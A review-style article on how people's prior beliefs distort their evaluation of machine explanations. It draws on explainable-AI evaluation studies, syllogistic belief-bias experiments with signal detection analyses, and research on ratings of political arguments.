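# Belief bias in human evaluation of machine explanations and how to control for it

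## What belief bias is and where it enters the evaluation of explanations

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument or explanation by how believable its conclusion is instead of how well the argument supports it. Psychologists know it mainly from experiments on syllogisms, in which people accept invalid arguments more readily when they already agree with the conclusion. It also matters in explainable AI, where researchers build methods for showing why a model produced an output and then test those methods on people. The participants' existing beliefs can affect the scores those methods receive.

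González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, showed participants a Wikipedia passage about the Normans and the question of when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded. A language model had already answered the question by selecting a stretch of the passage. Highlighting marked the ten words or word pieces that an explanation method had scored as most important to the model's choice. Participants had to mark the words the model had selected, whether or not they were the correct answer.

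The passage dates the Latin word to the 9th century. Anyone who reads that far can mark "9th century" and, if the model is accurate, get the item right without looking at the highlights. Suppose the model answers 75% of questions correctly, and a participant always knows the correct answer and gives it. That participant scores 75% at predicting the model, regardless of how good the highlights are or whether there are any. With a model that is right 15% of the time, the same participant scores 15%. This belief-only strategy consists of answering from prior belief and ignoring the explanation. Participants in the study who saw no highlights showed a similar tendency, matching an accurate model's answers nearly three times as often as a poor model's.

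Participants can also form the belief during the task. Few know beforehand when a Latin word was first recorded, but they can find out by reading the passage, without using the explanation. This is a somewhat loose use of the term "belief bias". In the psychology experiments, a biased person misjudges an argument. In the Norman case, the participant may never judge the highlights, and it is the researcher who makes the mistake, by crediting the explanation method with the score.

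Confirmation bias is broader than belief bias. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines it as both seeking and interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs or expectations, whereas belief bias can appear when someone else has laid out the whole argument. Motivated reasoning requires a wish, since *The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) concerns people who reach the conclusions they want. Belief bias does not, because a person can believe the answer is the 9th century without wanting it to be. Automation bias usually works in the opposite direction to belief bias, leading people to favour an automated system's output over their own judgement.

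### What participants see and what researchers ask of them

A machine explanation is anything a person sees as an account of why a model gave its output. One common type, feature attribution, gives each part of the input a score for its contribution. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the real model's behaviour around a single input and uses the coefficients as scores. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used LIME for two tasks and displayed the scores in two standard ways. In one task, participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 and saw a bar chart with one bar per attribute, pointing right if the attribute pushed the prediction above the threshold and left if below. In the other, they guessed a person's profession from an online biography, with the most influential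 words in red if they supported the model's prediction and in blue if they favoured another profession. Darker shades marked larger scores.

Other explanations contain no scores. Example-based explanations present similar cases from the training data, often with their correct labels. Language models can also write their own explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) lists the main forms: a chain of reasoning steps, a list of the words that mattered, or a statement of how the output would have changed if the input had been different.

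Researchers then give participants one of four tasks. The simplest is to rate how convincing, clear or helpful an explanation is. In forward prediction, the task in the Norman case, participants predict the model's output from the input and usually an explanation. In model selection, they see explanations from two models for the same input and pick the model likely to perform better on new material. In the fourth task, they see the model's answer alongside the explanation and either decide whether the answer is right or give a final answer of their own.

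In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers with quantitative human tests and found that, ratings aside, every measure concerned the correct answer, the model's answer, or whether the model had made an error. Let Y be the correct answer and Ŷ the model's answer, and let Z be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A participant who knows Y and sees Ŷ can work out Z by comparing them, so the explanation adds nothing. Hiding Ŷ only partly helps, because the participant can still use Y to guess it.

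Chen, Feng and colleagues call tasks "emulation tasks" when people already know the answer because the dataset's labels came from people. Examples are reading comprehension, topic classification and object recognition. In "discovery tasks", such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or spotting a fake hotel review, people don't know the answer but usually have opinions about it. The two types are ends of a spectrum, and people's knowledge is imperfect even in reading comprehension.

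### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether belief bias undermines an evaluation depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible explanations of a model's decisions, but nothing in that training ties them to how the model decided.

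Their argument for separating plausibility from faithfulness starts with the harm of confusing them. A judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because a legal decision now rests on reasons the model never used.

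Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. Human approval therefore measures plausibility. Using gold answers, the ones a dataset counts as correct, causes the same problem because they reflect human ideas of what the model should do, while a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

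Better decisions by users also do not show that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more errors and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented the model's reasons. The example is extreme, but a milder form of the effect requires only that explanations tend to look better when the model is right.

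Forward prediction is arguably a better test of faithfulness than ratings are. Researchers score predictions against the model's output, so finding an explanation agreeable doesn't in itself improve a participant's score, and an explanation that leads people to predict the wrong output has plausibly misdescribed the model. This assumes that people base their predictions on the explanation. The belief-only strategy violates that assumption, so belief bias is a more serious problem here than in a survey of whether customers like an explanation. A company that only wants to know what its customers find convincing can take their ratings at face value, even if their beliefs influence them.

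The distinction matters more for explanations written by language models. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training on huge amounts of human text, and then on human feedback, makes these models good at producing reasons that sound right, while researchers have no agreed way to measure whether the reasons are faithful. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not estimate how often reasons that sound right are unfaithful.

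Herman (2017) gave an earlier warning about the evaluations themselves in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or patience. Users tend to understand and trust models that match their expectations. Herman argued that when those expectations are wrong, human evaluation at some point rewards an explanation for resembling the user's mistake. Herman called the wider problem "implicit human cognitive bias" and argued that publication would make it worse, because journals and conferences publish the methods with the best scores, other researchers copy them, and the field unintentionally comes to favour explanations people like.

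Herman proposed two remedies. Designers could first build the most accurate explanation they can, check it against the model without human judges, and only then simplify it for users, for instance by cutting a decision tree 40 levels deep down to 10. Or they could write the user's beliefs into the objective that the explanation method optimises. Herman's example is a term for "user conviction":

C × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

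Here C ranges from 0 to 1 and represents how much users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Minimising the term pulls the explanation towards the user's expectations, which does not by itself make the explanation more accurate. However, the term lets designers see this pull and reduce it. Herman conceded that collecting what users know is expensive, and that any trait left out of the formula would continue to bias the result unnoticed. The paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how large the bias is.

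### Beliefs about the answer, the evidence and the system

So far, "belief" has mostly meant belief about the right answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while judging a model's predictions, and identified intuitions about the outcome, the features of the case, and the limits of AI. The sample was small and 42% of participants claimed expertise in machine learning, so the study cannot establish how common each kind of intuition is among ordinary crowdworkers. It still provides a useful list of what can influence a judgement.

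One participant who was shown a truck driver's profile relied on a belief about the right answer, recalling that some truck drivers earn good money and deciding to "ignore the AI prediction". Others sometimes decided without checking the explanation when they had a strong hunch that agreed with the model. Forward prediction is very vulnerable to this belief when the model is usually right. Ratings are vulnerable too, since a rater who accepts the answer has less reason to find fault with the explanation. Model selection is also vulnerable if the display reveals each model's answer, as highlights in reading comprehension often do. When the task is to judge whether an answer is right, knowing the answer legitimately helps, but the researcher can no longer tell how much the explanation contributed.

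People also hold beliefs about which evidence ought to matter. One participant in the think-aloud study reached the same prediction as the model but was still surprised at how much weight it put on age. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, describes users who trust a model less because its highlights fall on punctuation when they expected content words, even where the model's decision was sound. These beliefs affect ratings and model selection most, because picking the model with the more sensible highlights is close to what participants are told to do. They also affect forward prediction, though less obviously. One of the models in the study by González and colleagues had learned to answer with the first occurrence of the question's last word, which in the Norman case is "recorded". Because that is an absurd answer to a question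 about a date, a participant may overlook the highlight that reveals the model's rule.

An experiment by Chen, Feng and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the effects of these two beliefs in the test where people judge an answer. Participants saw eight invented profiles, each listing only education and age, with a prediction of high or low income and a label naming the attribute that had supposedly decided it. The analysis covered the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the prediction fitted those beliefs and the label named education, they agreed with the prediction 90.71% of the time. When the label named age instead, agreement fell to 83.57%. Only the explanation had changed, so this drop of about seven points is the effect of the belief about evidence. Reversing the prediction while keeping age as the label lowered agreement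 to 25.00%, a drop about eight times as large, so the belief about the answer had the greater effect. The profiles were highly simplified, and the explanation was a single word, which probably made it easy to disregard.

People rely on beliefs about the system's competence when the other two kinds of belief don't help them judge. Some think-aloud participants discounted a prediction when the explanation gave a large weight to gender, because they expected machine-learning models to pick up social biases. Another participant, who was unfamiliar with an occupation, felt more comfortable relying on the model. Such trust can turn into overreliance, the habit of following an AI system when it is wrong, and it mainly affects the test in which people judge answers.

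Chen, Feng and colleagues showed another 106 people the same profiles with the attributes renamed "feature A" and "feature B". With no intuitions about the attributes to rely on, these participants agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the 136 who saw the real names. Part of that gap comes from the choice of items, because half of the predictions ran against common intuition and someone relying only on intuition would have agreed half the time.

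Beliefs about the model's competence can also affect forward prediction, because it makes sense for people to predict that the model will give their own answer only if they think the model is good. Someone who thinks it is poor has to guess where it goes wrong. Ratings may depend on a person's general opinion of AI. In model selection, that opinion applies to both models and should largely cancel out, unless something on the screen suggests that one is more capable.

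## Laboratory experiments with syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, which depends only on the argument's form. By putting different words into the same form, psychologists can therefore greatly change how believable the conclusion is without changing whether the argument is valid. Explanations of a model's output rarely have such an exact standard of quality, so syllogisms isolate the effect of belief better than most tests of explanations.

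### The two-by-two design

Reports that people favour arguments with agreeable conclusions go back at least to 1928. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, considered much of the early evidence weak because some studies had no significance tests, others used badly worded problems, and some asked people to judge validity and believability in the same session, so that one judgement could affect the other. Misread premises were another possible explanation for errors. People often read "All A are B" as if it also meant "All B are A", and can then reach a wrong answer by reasoning correctly from the misread premise. Evans and colleagues ruled out errors from this misreading by using only premises of the forms "No A are B" and "Some C are B", which stay true when reversed.

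They then crossed validity with believability to get four kinds of problem:

| Problem | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | 46% |
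| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | 8% |

The conclusion of the valid, believable argument follows because the inexpensive addictive things in its second premise cannot be cigarettes. The invalid, believable argument has the same true conclusion, but its premises don't guarantee it, because they could be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. A separate group of 32 people rated the conclusions on a seven-point scale, giving the believable ones about 6 on average and the unbelievable ones about 3.

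The participants were 24 undergraduates. Each solved one problem of each kind, on four different topics. The premises of each problem appeared in a passage of about 80 words that resembled a news article. The instructions told participants to assume the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

Three quantities summarise the results. The logic effect is the difference validity makes, averaged over believable and unbelievable conclusions. The belief effect is the difference believability makes, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. The interaction is how much the effect of validity changes with believability.

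Logic effect = (.92 + .46)/2 − (.92 + .08)/2 = .69 − .50 = .19

Belief effect = (.92 + .92)/2 − (.46 + .08)/2 = .92 − .27 = .65

Interaction = (.92 − .92) − (.46 − .08) = 0 − .38 = −.38

Believability changed acceptance more than three times as much as validity did. Participants were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. The interaction is negative because validity changed acceptance of unbelievable conclusions by 38 percentage points but did not affect acceptance of believable ones.

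With 24 people, each person changes a percentage by about four points, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Evans and colleagues ran two larger experiments, with less extreme results. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Logic effect | Belief effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
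| 1 (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% | 19 | 65 | −38 |
| 2 (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% | 34.5 | 38.5 | −29 |
| 3 (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% | 35.5 | 49.5 | −23 |

The second experiment tested whether the news-style passage or the request to explain one's answer had caused the bias. One group saw only the premises, another thought aloud, and another did not have to speak. Belief bias appeared in every group. The third experiment used another form of syllogism and put more stress on logical necessity. Its interaction fell just short of statistical significance (p = .067) but was in the same direction as before.

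Participants' spoken explanations suggest how they judged valid arguments whose conclusions were hard to believe. In the second experiment, 25 of the 48 people who gave explanations mentioned both premises, and 24 of those 25 accepted the conclusion, compared with only five of the other 23. Those who mentioned both premises seem to have used the argument and the others to have ignored it, but Evans and colleagues noted that participants may have decided first and then produced reasons to match. People also don't seem to fall into two fixed types. In the third experiment, each person judged two valid arguments with conclusions that were hard to believe. Nine of the 16 who accepted the first conclusion accepted the other, compared with eight of the 16 who rejected the first.

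### Theories of the interaction

The general preference for believable conclusions was unsurprising. Theorists have focused mostly on the interaction between validity and believability, because it suggests that belief affects how well people reason as well as which answer they prefer.

According to the selective scrutiny account, people accept a conclusion they agree with and examine the argument only if they disagree. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992), treats this as one of the two main explanations. The strict form of the account predicts that validity makes no difference to whether people accept believable conclusions. The first experiment fits this exactly, but in the second and third, when conclusions were believable, people accepted valid arguments 20 and 24 percentage points more often than invalid ones. People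 must therefore examine at least some arguments whose conclusions they agree with, even if they do so less often or less carefully.

The other explanation in that paper is misinterpreted necessity. The invalid conclusions in these experiments are possible given the premises but not certain, and people who don't understand that "possible" is insufficient may judge a conclusion by whether they believe it. This account predicts belief bias for invalid arguments but not for valid ones, whose conclusions follow necessarily from the premises. Yet believability changed the acceptance of valid arguments by 46, 24 and 38 points in the three experiments. Misinterpreted necessity could still explain why the bias is larger for invalid arguments, but it cannot be the only cause.

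According to mental-model theory, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is true there too. Take the invalid, unbelievable problem in the first table. A reasoner might first imagine some expensive cigarettes that are not addictive and, separately, some inexpensive things that are, so the conclusion seems to hold. Because the conclusion is hard to believe, the reasoner looks for another situation that fits the premises, finds one in which every cigarette is addictive, and rejects the argument. If the conclusion had been believable, the reasoner would have stopped at the first situation. The theory therefore predicts that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions, provided the premises allow more than one situation.

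*Necessity, possibility and belief* (Evans, Handley and Harper, 2001) helped to develop selective processing theory, in which people start from the conclusion. If they believe it, they look for a situation that confirms it, and if they don't, they look for one that refutes it. An invalid argument whose conclusion is possible given its premises allows both, so people's answers depend largely on which one they look for. A valid argument allows no refutation, so the search should produce little belief bias. The theory has to assume a separate preference for answering "valid" when the conclusion is believable to explain the bias that still occurs with valid arguments.

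Transitive-chain theory makes the opposite prediction. It holds that people find it harder to store and combine information they disbelieve, so they should reason worse about unbelievable conclusions. Evans and colleagues counted the interaction they found as evidence against the theory.

How to interpret ratings of machine explanations depends on which kind of account is right. If people barely examine arguments they agree with, their ratings of explanations for answers they accept contain little information about the explanations. If belief only makes them readier to say "good", the ratings are too high but may still separate better explanations from worse ones. Signal detection theory can, at least in principle, distinguish these possibilities.

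### Signal detection theory

Researchers first used signal detection theory widely to study perception and memory. Applied to syllogisms, the theory assumes that each argument gives a person an impression of how strong it is. These impressions vary, but valid arguments seem stronger on average than invalid ones. The person answers "valid" when the impression exceeds their threshold, called the criterion.

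Two separate things then determine the answers. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average strength of valid and invalid arguments. Response bias, written c, is the position of the criterion. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the proportion of valid arguments a person accepts, and F is the proportion of invalid arguments they accept. The function z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones. A negative c means that the person leans toward answering "valid", and a positive c means that they lean toward "invalid". The formulas assume that impressions of valid arguments vary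 as much as impressions of invalid ones.

The interaction can mislead because it can appear even when a person's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments has not changed. Suppose the average strength of invalid arguments is 0 and that of valid arguments is 1, so that d′ is 1. With the criterion at −0.5, the person accepts 93% of valid and 69% of invalid arguments, a gap of 24 percentage points. With the criterion at 0.5, the person accepts 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. (The formula measures c from the midpoint between the two averages, so these positions correspond to c = −1 and c = 0.) The gap is smaller with the more lenient criterion because both acceptance rates are closer to 100%.

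If believable conclusions produce the lenient criterion and unbelievable ones the strict criterion, subtracting acceptance rates will give an interaction of −.14. A researcher may wrongly infer from this that people reason better when they disbelieve the conclusion, and collecting more data will only make the researcher more confident in that mistake.

The same thing can happen in a comparison of explanation methods. Suppose people judge whether a model's answers are right. With one method's explanations, they accept 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones. With the other method's, they accept 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. If half the model's answers are right, people make the correct decision 62% of the time with the first method and 69% with the second. The second method produces better decisions on these items, but d′ is 1 in both cases. The second method's advantage comes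 from making people more cautious, and it would shrink or reverse if the model were right much more often.

Applying the formulas to the 1983 percentages does not remove the interaction. In the three experiments, d′ is 0, 0.7 and 0.9 for believable conclusions, and 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. However, these calculations pool everyone's answers, which can distort d′.

### The dispute over whether belief affects reasoning

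Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, argued that researchers could not infer the effect of belief on reasoning directly from acceptance rates. They analysed 22 earlier studies and found that the data were too sparse to distinguish between the competing accounts. Each study provided only two independent numbers for believable conclusions and two for unbelievable ones, fewer than a model needs to separate reasoning from guessing.

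Their own model had no continuous impression of strength. With probability r, a person works out whether the argument is valid. Otherwise the person guesses, saying "valid" with probability g. If r is the same for valid and invalid arguments, the acceptance rates are:

Valid arguments: r + (1 − r)g

Invalid arguments: (1 − r)g

The difference between them is r, whatever the value of g. So in this simple version, the gap in acceptance rates measures reasoning, and a tendency to guess "valid" cannot affect it. Signal detection theory, however, implies that the gap changes with the criterion. Much of the dispute was about which of these models fits people better.

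To obtain enough data, Klauer and colleagues told different groups that one sixth, half or five sixths of the arguments were valid. They expected this to change how people guessed but not how well they reasoned. Their analysis still found an effect of believability on reasoning, in line with most theories.

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, tested the two accounts in three experiments. Participants rated their confidence after each answer, which gave six levels from "surely invalid" to "surely valid". Each boundary between levels acts as a stricter or more lenient criterion, so researchers can plot acceptance of valid arguments against acceptance of invalid ones at several points, producing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The guessing model in its original form predicts a straight ROC, and signal detection theory predicts a curved one.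 The ROCs were curved, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay along the same curve, which means sensitivity was the same for both. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief bias was purely a response bias.

Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that a guessing model can also produce curved lines if it allows people to use the confidence scale in different ways. Their revised model fitted the data better than signal detection theory and again showed an effect of belief on reasoning. Dube and colleagues answered with simulations suggesting that the revised model fitted better only because it was flexible enough to fit almost anything. The experiments also differed in length. Winiger, Singmann and Kellen (2018), in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets*, point out that participants in the work of Klauer and colleagues solved eight to twelve problems, while signal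 detection studies usually set 32 to 64. Syllogisms are tiring, and people facing dozens of them may stop making the effort the theories describe.

Both sides had also pooled answers from different people. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two imaginary people, both with a d′ of 1. The cautious one accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments, and the lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Averaging their rates gives 57% and 28%, for which d′ is only 0.76. If people differ more in leniency when conclusions are believable, pooling lowers d′ more for those conclusions and creates a difference in reasoning that no individual shows. Pooling can also hide a real difference in reasoning.

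Their meta-analysis avoided the problem by jointly estimating values for each person, form of syllogism and study. It covered 993 people in 22 data sets with confidence ratings, most of them already published. Estimated sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with 95% intervals of 0.46 to 0.78 and 0.52 to 0.83. The data favoured a difference very close to zero by a factor of about seven. The intervals are wide enough to allow a small difference, but the large effect on reasoning that most theories predict did not appear. Nearly all the studies used the same 16 of the 512 possible forms of syllogism, so the result may not extend to other forms.

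The meta-analysis also showed that researchers can estimate sensitivity from yes-or-no answers, provided they model individuals separately and performance is not close to perfect. Dube and colleagues had found that impressions of valid and invalid arguments varied by different amounts, which makes d′ unreliable when it is calculated from yes-or-no answers. Trippas and colleagues found no such inequality once they allowed for differences between people, except in one set of very easy problems. When they deliberately pooled participants' data, the inequality returned for unbelievable conclusions.

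An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects in different people. One of the 22 data sets included the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and the question is how long five workers need to make five. The tempting answer is five days, but the right answer is 100. The 111 people who solved at least one puzzle had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The 71 who solved none had a d′ of 0.49 and 0.55, respectively. People inclined to reflect seem to reason better when they disbelieve a conclusion, as mental-model theory predicts, while the others reason poorly either way. This contrast comes from a single data set, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

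Even a finding of equal sensitivity does not settle what "response bias" means. Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, explain that signal detection theory can only be used to measure the distance between an argument's strength and the criterion. Lowering the criterion by half a unit for believable conclusions has the same effect on answers as making every believable argument seem half a unit stronger. Researchers usually describe the result as a change in the criterion because they fix the strength of invalid arguments at zero for both kinds of conclusion. Trippas and colleagues instead fixed the outermost confidence boundaries, so the effect of belief appeared in the strengths. Valid arguments averaged 1.05 with believable conclusions and 0.79 with unbelievable ones, while invalid arguments averaged 0.62 and 0.32, respectively.

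Singmann and Kellen doubt that people change their criterion from one problem to the next, since memory experiments suggest that they seldom do. If they are right, people who accept a bad argument for a believable conclusion do so at least partly because the argument seems better to them. People might be able to correct a lenient criterion when someone points it out, but they may not notice that their beliefs have improved their impression of an argument.

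Winiger and colleagues tried to avoid both confidence ratings and information about how many arguments were valid. They gave 354 people online eight syllogisms each and added "I don't know" to the usual two answers, which supplied enough data to fit a guessing model. Belief clearly affected guessing, with the evidence favouring an effect by a factor of 16 to 232, depending on the effect size assumed beforehand. The evidence for an effect on reasoning itself was inconclusive, with no factor larger than two in either direction. Because each person solved so few problems, this result is compatible with no effect or a modest one. Under each of the rival analyses, belief changes how readily people answer "valid".

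### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Many psychologists explain belief bias with dual-process theory, in which a fast, intuitive process competes with slow, deliberate reasoning. If belief supplies the fast answer, hurrying people should increase the bias. Evans and Curtis-Holmes reported this result in *Rapid responding increases belief bias* (2005). They used indices based on raw acceptance rates, so the changes they found are open to the same objections as the interaction.

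Signal detection analysis gives some evidence that time pressure harms reasoning itself. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* (Hayes, Heit and Rotello, 2014) describes experiments in which people judged whether one statement about a category followed from another. Under time pressure, they became less sensitive to validity and relied more on how similar the premise and conclusion were. Similarity differs from believability, but both let people answer without working through the logic. Crowdworkers who earn a fixed amount per explanation also have a reason to hurry, although these experiments do not measure how much hurrying affects their ratings.

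It is less clear whether people notice a conflict between logic and belief before they answer. In the first of two experiments in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016), 157 participants took longer and made more errors when validity and believability disagreed. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* interprets such delays as time spent resolving a conflict between two parallel processes. A more recent paper, *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, questions this interpretation. Invalid arguments often make up half the problems in these studies, and researchers commonly average results across valid and invalid ones. If delays or loss of confidence on the invalid arguments have some other cause, the average will appear to show sensitivity to logic when there is none.

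Telling people to judge only the logic has done little to reduce belief bias. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues told participants to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, and repeated this at the end of the instructions. People still accepted 67% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 66% in the previous experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants and numbers of problems, but it suggests that the bias does not come mainly from misunderstanding the task. Asking participants to judge an explanation "on its merits" is therefore unlikely to remove the influence of their beliefs.

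Removing the surrounding passage may reduce belief bias a little. In the second experiment, the group that saw only the premises accepted 44% of the invalid, believable arguments, compared with 63% to 75% in the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 16 people per group, only a very large difference would have been.

Thinking ability has a clearer influence. Trippas, Handley and Verde gave 76 students 64 syllogisms and a short test of abstract reasoning. Among the higher scorers, response bias (c) was −0.41 for believable conclusions and 0.01 for unbelievable ones, a shift of 0.42. Among the lower scorers it went from −0.80 to 0.26, a shift of 1.06, which is about two and a half times as large. The lower scorers were also worse at telling valid from invalid arguments, with an overall sensitivity of 0.42, compared with 1.06 for the higher scorers. Across all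 76 students, sensitivity was somewhat higher for unbelievable conclusions, unlike in the larger meta-analysis, which includes these students.

In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Berthet (2021) reviews evidence that performance on tests of cognitive biases is only moderately related to cognitive ability, and that belief bias can be measured reliably in individuals if the test has several items. More able or more educated raters may therefore show less belief bias as a group, but some of them will still be much more susceptible than others.

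Trippas, Handley and Verde ran their experiment mainly to test whether a hard-to-read font makes people think more carefully, as an earlier study had reported. Half the students read the problems in small, light grey italic script, and the rest read them in a plain bold font. The script made students reason worse, with a sensitivity of 0.51 compared with 0.92 for the bold font, but it had no detectable effect on how far belief shifted their response bias. This is a reason to keep displays equally legible when comparing explanation methods, since a difference in presentation can change people's judgements even if their beliefs have the same influence.

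Group discussion has so far improved people's evaluation of syllogisms only modestly. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reports two studies in which groups evaluated syllogisms better than individuals did and showed slightly less belief bias. The improvement was smaller than earlier researchers had found when groups tackled the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Group members who share a belief about the conclusion may have little reason to challenge one another, but the studies' overall results do not establish that this explains the small gain.

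## Experiments with everyday arguments

Machine explanations are more like everyday arguments than like syllogisms. Highlighted words or a written rationale can give someone a reason to accept a model's answer, but they rarely prove it. Nearly every argument in a newspaper is also invalid by the standards of formal logic. The quality of an everyday argument depends on its content, so researchers have to write good and bad versions themselves and cannot prove from the form alone that one is better.

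Results from syllogisms may not carry over to everyday arguments. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, cite an earlier experiment in which how much belief bias people showed with formal arguments did not predict how much they showed with informal ones. Syllogism experiments use claims such as "cigarettes are addictive", which almost everyone accepts, whereas experiments with everyday arguments usually use disputed claims. The advantage of disputed claims is that some participants believe an argument's conclusion and others don't, so its wording alone cannot explain why they rate it differently. The disadvantage is that researchers cannot assign political beliefs at random.

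### Ratings of political arguments

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) report three experiments on political arguments. In the basic procedure, participants said how strongly they believed eight claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of one argument about each. In the first two experiments, good arguments gave statistics or causal explanations, such as a comparison of gun homicides in the United States with those in similar countries. Bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the experiments, 49 other people compared the two versions to check that the good ones seemed better.

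In *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but agreement with the conclusion had a larger effect, roughly three times as large in the first experiment. Stating their beliefs first might have led participants to think those beliefs should count, so half of the participants in the second experiment rated the arguments first. The order made no apparent difference.

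The third experiment included inconsistent arguments, which mixed evidence for and against their own conclusion. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on each side preferred the version that matched their politics. Hedrih takes this to confirm that prior belief determined the ratings. It is good evidence, but people may hold a belief because they already find one side's evidence more convincing, which would give them a reason to prefer the version that reaches their conclusion. Changing people's beliefs experimentally would help separate these explanations, and Deans-Browne told Hedrih that this was the next step.

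In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) report a similar comparison using ratings from 152 Americans. Every argument was 75 words long. Appeals to authority relied mainly on endorsement by a well-known person or organisation, such as President Biden's support for abortion rights. On a six-point scale, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones 0.66 points above appeals to authority.

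Each additional point of belief in a claim, on a seven-point scale, raised ratings of supporting arguments by 0.30 points and lowered ratings of opposing arguments by 0.35. On average, moving from one end of the belief scale to the other therefore changed ratings by 1.95 points (6 steps × 0.325). In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) repeated the ratings with 112 people, using only good and inconsistent arguments. Each point of belief changed ratings by 0.20 points, or 1.2 across the scale.

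| Study | Arguments compared | Quality effect | Largest belief effect | Belief effect ÷ quality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues | Good and authority-based | 1.45 | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues | Good and inconsistent | 0.79 | 1.95 | 2.5 |
| Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues | Good and inconsistent | 0.68 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The ratio depends on the materials, since worse bad arguments would have made quality look more important. The belief effect also compares people at opposite extremes of belief. The results therefore show that belief can outweigh a clear difference in quality, but not that belief generally matters more. By the 2024 estimates, someone would rate an appeal to authority for a conclusion they consider extremely true about half a point above a good argument for one they consider extremely false. The difference in quality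 between two competing explanation methods may well be smaller than the difference between a good argument and an appeal to authority.

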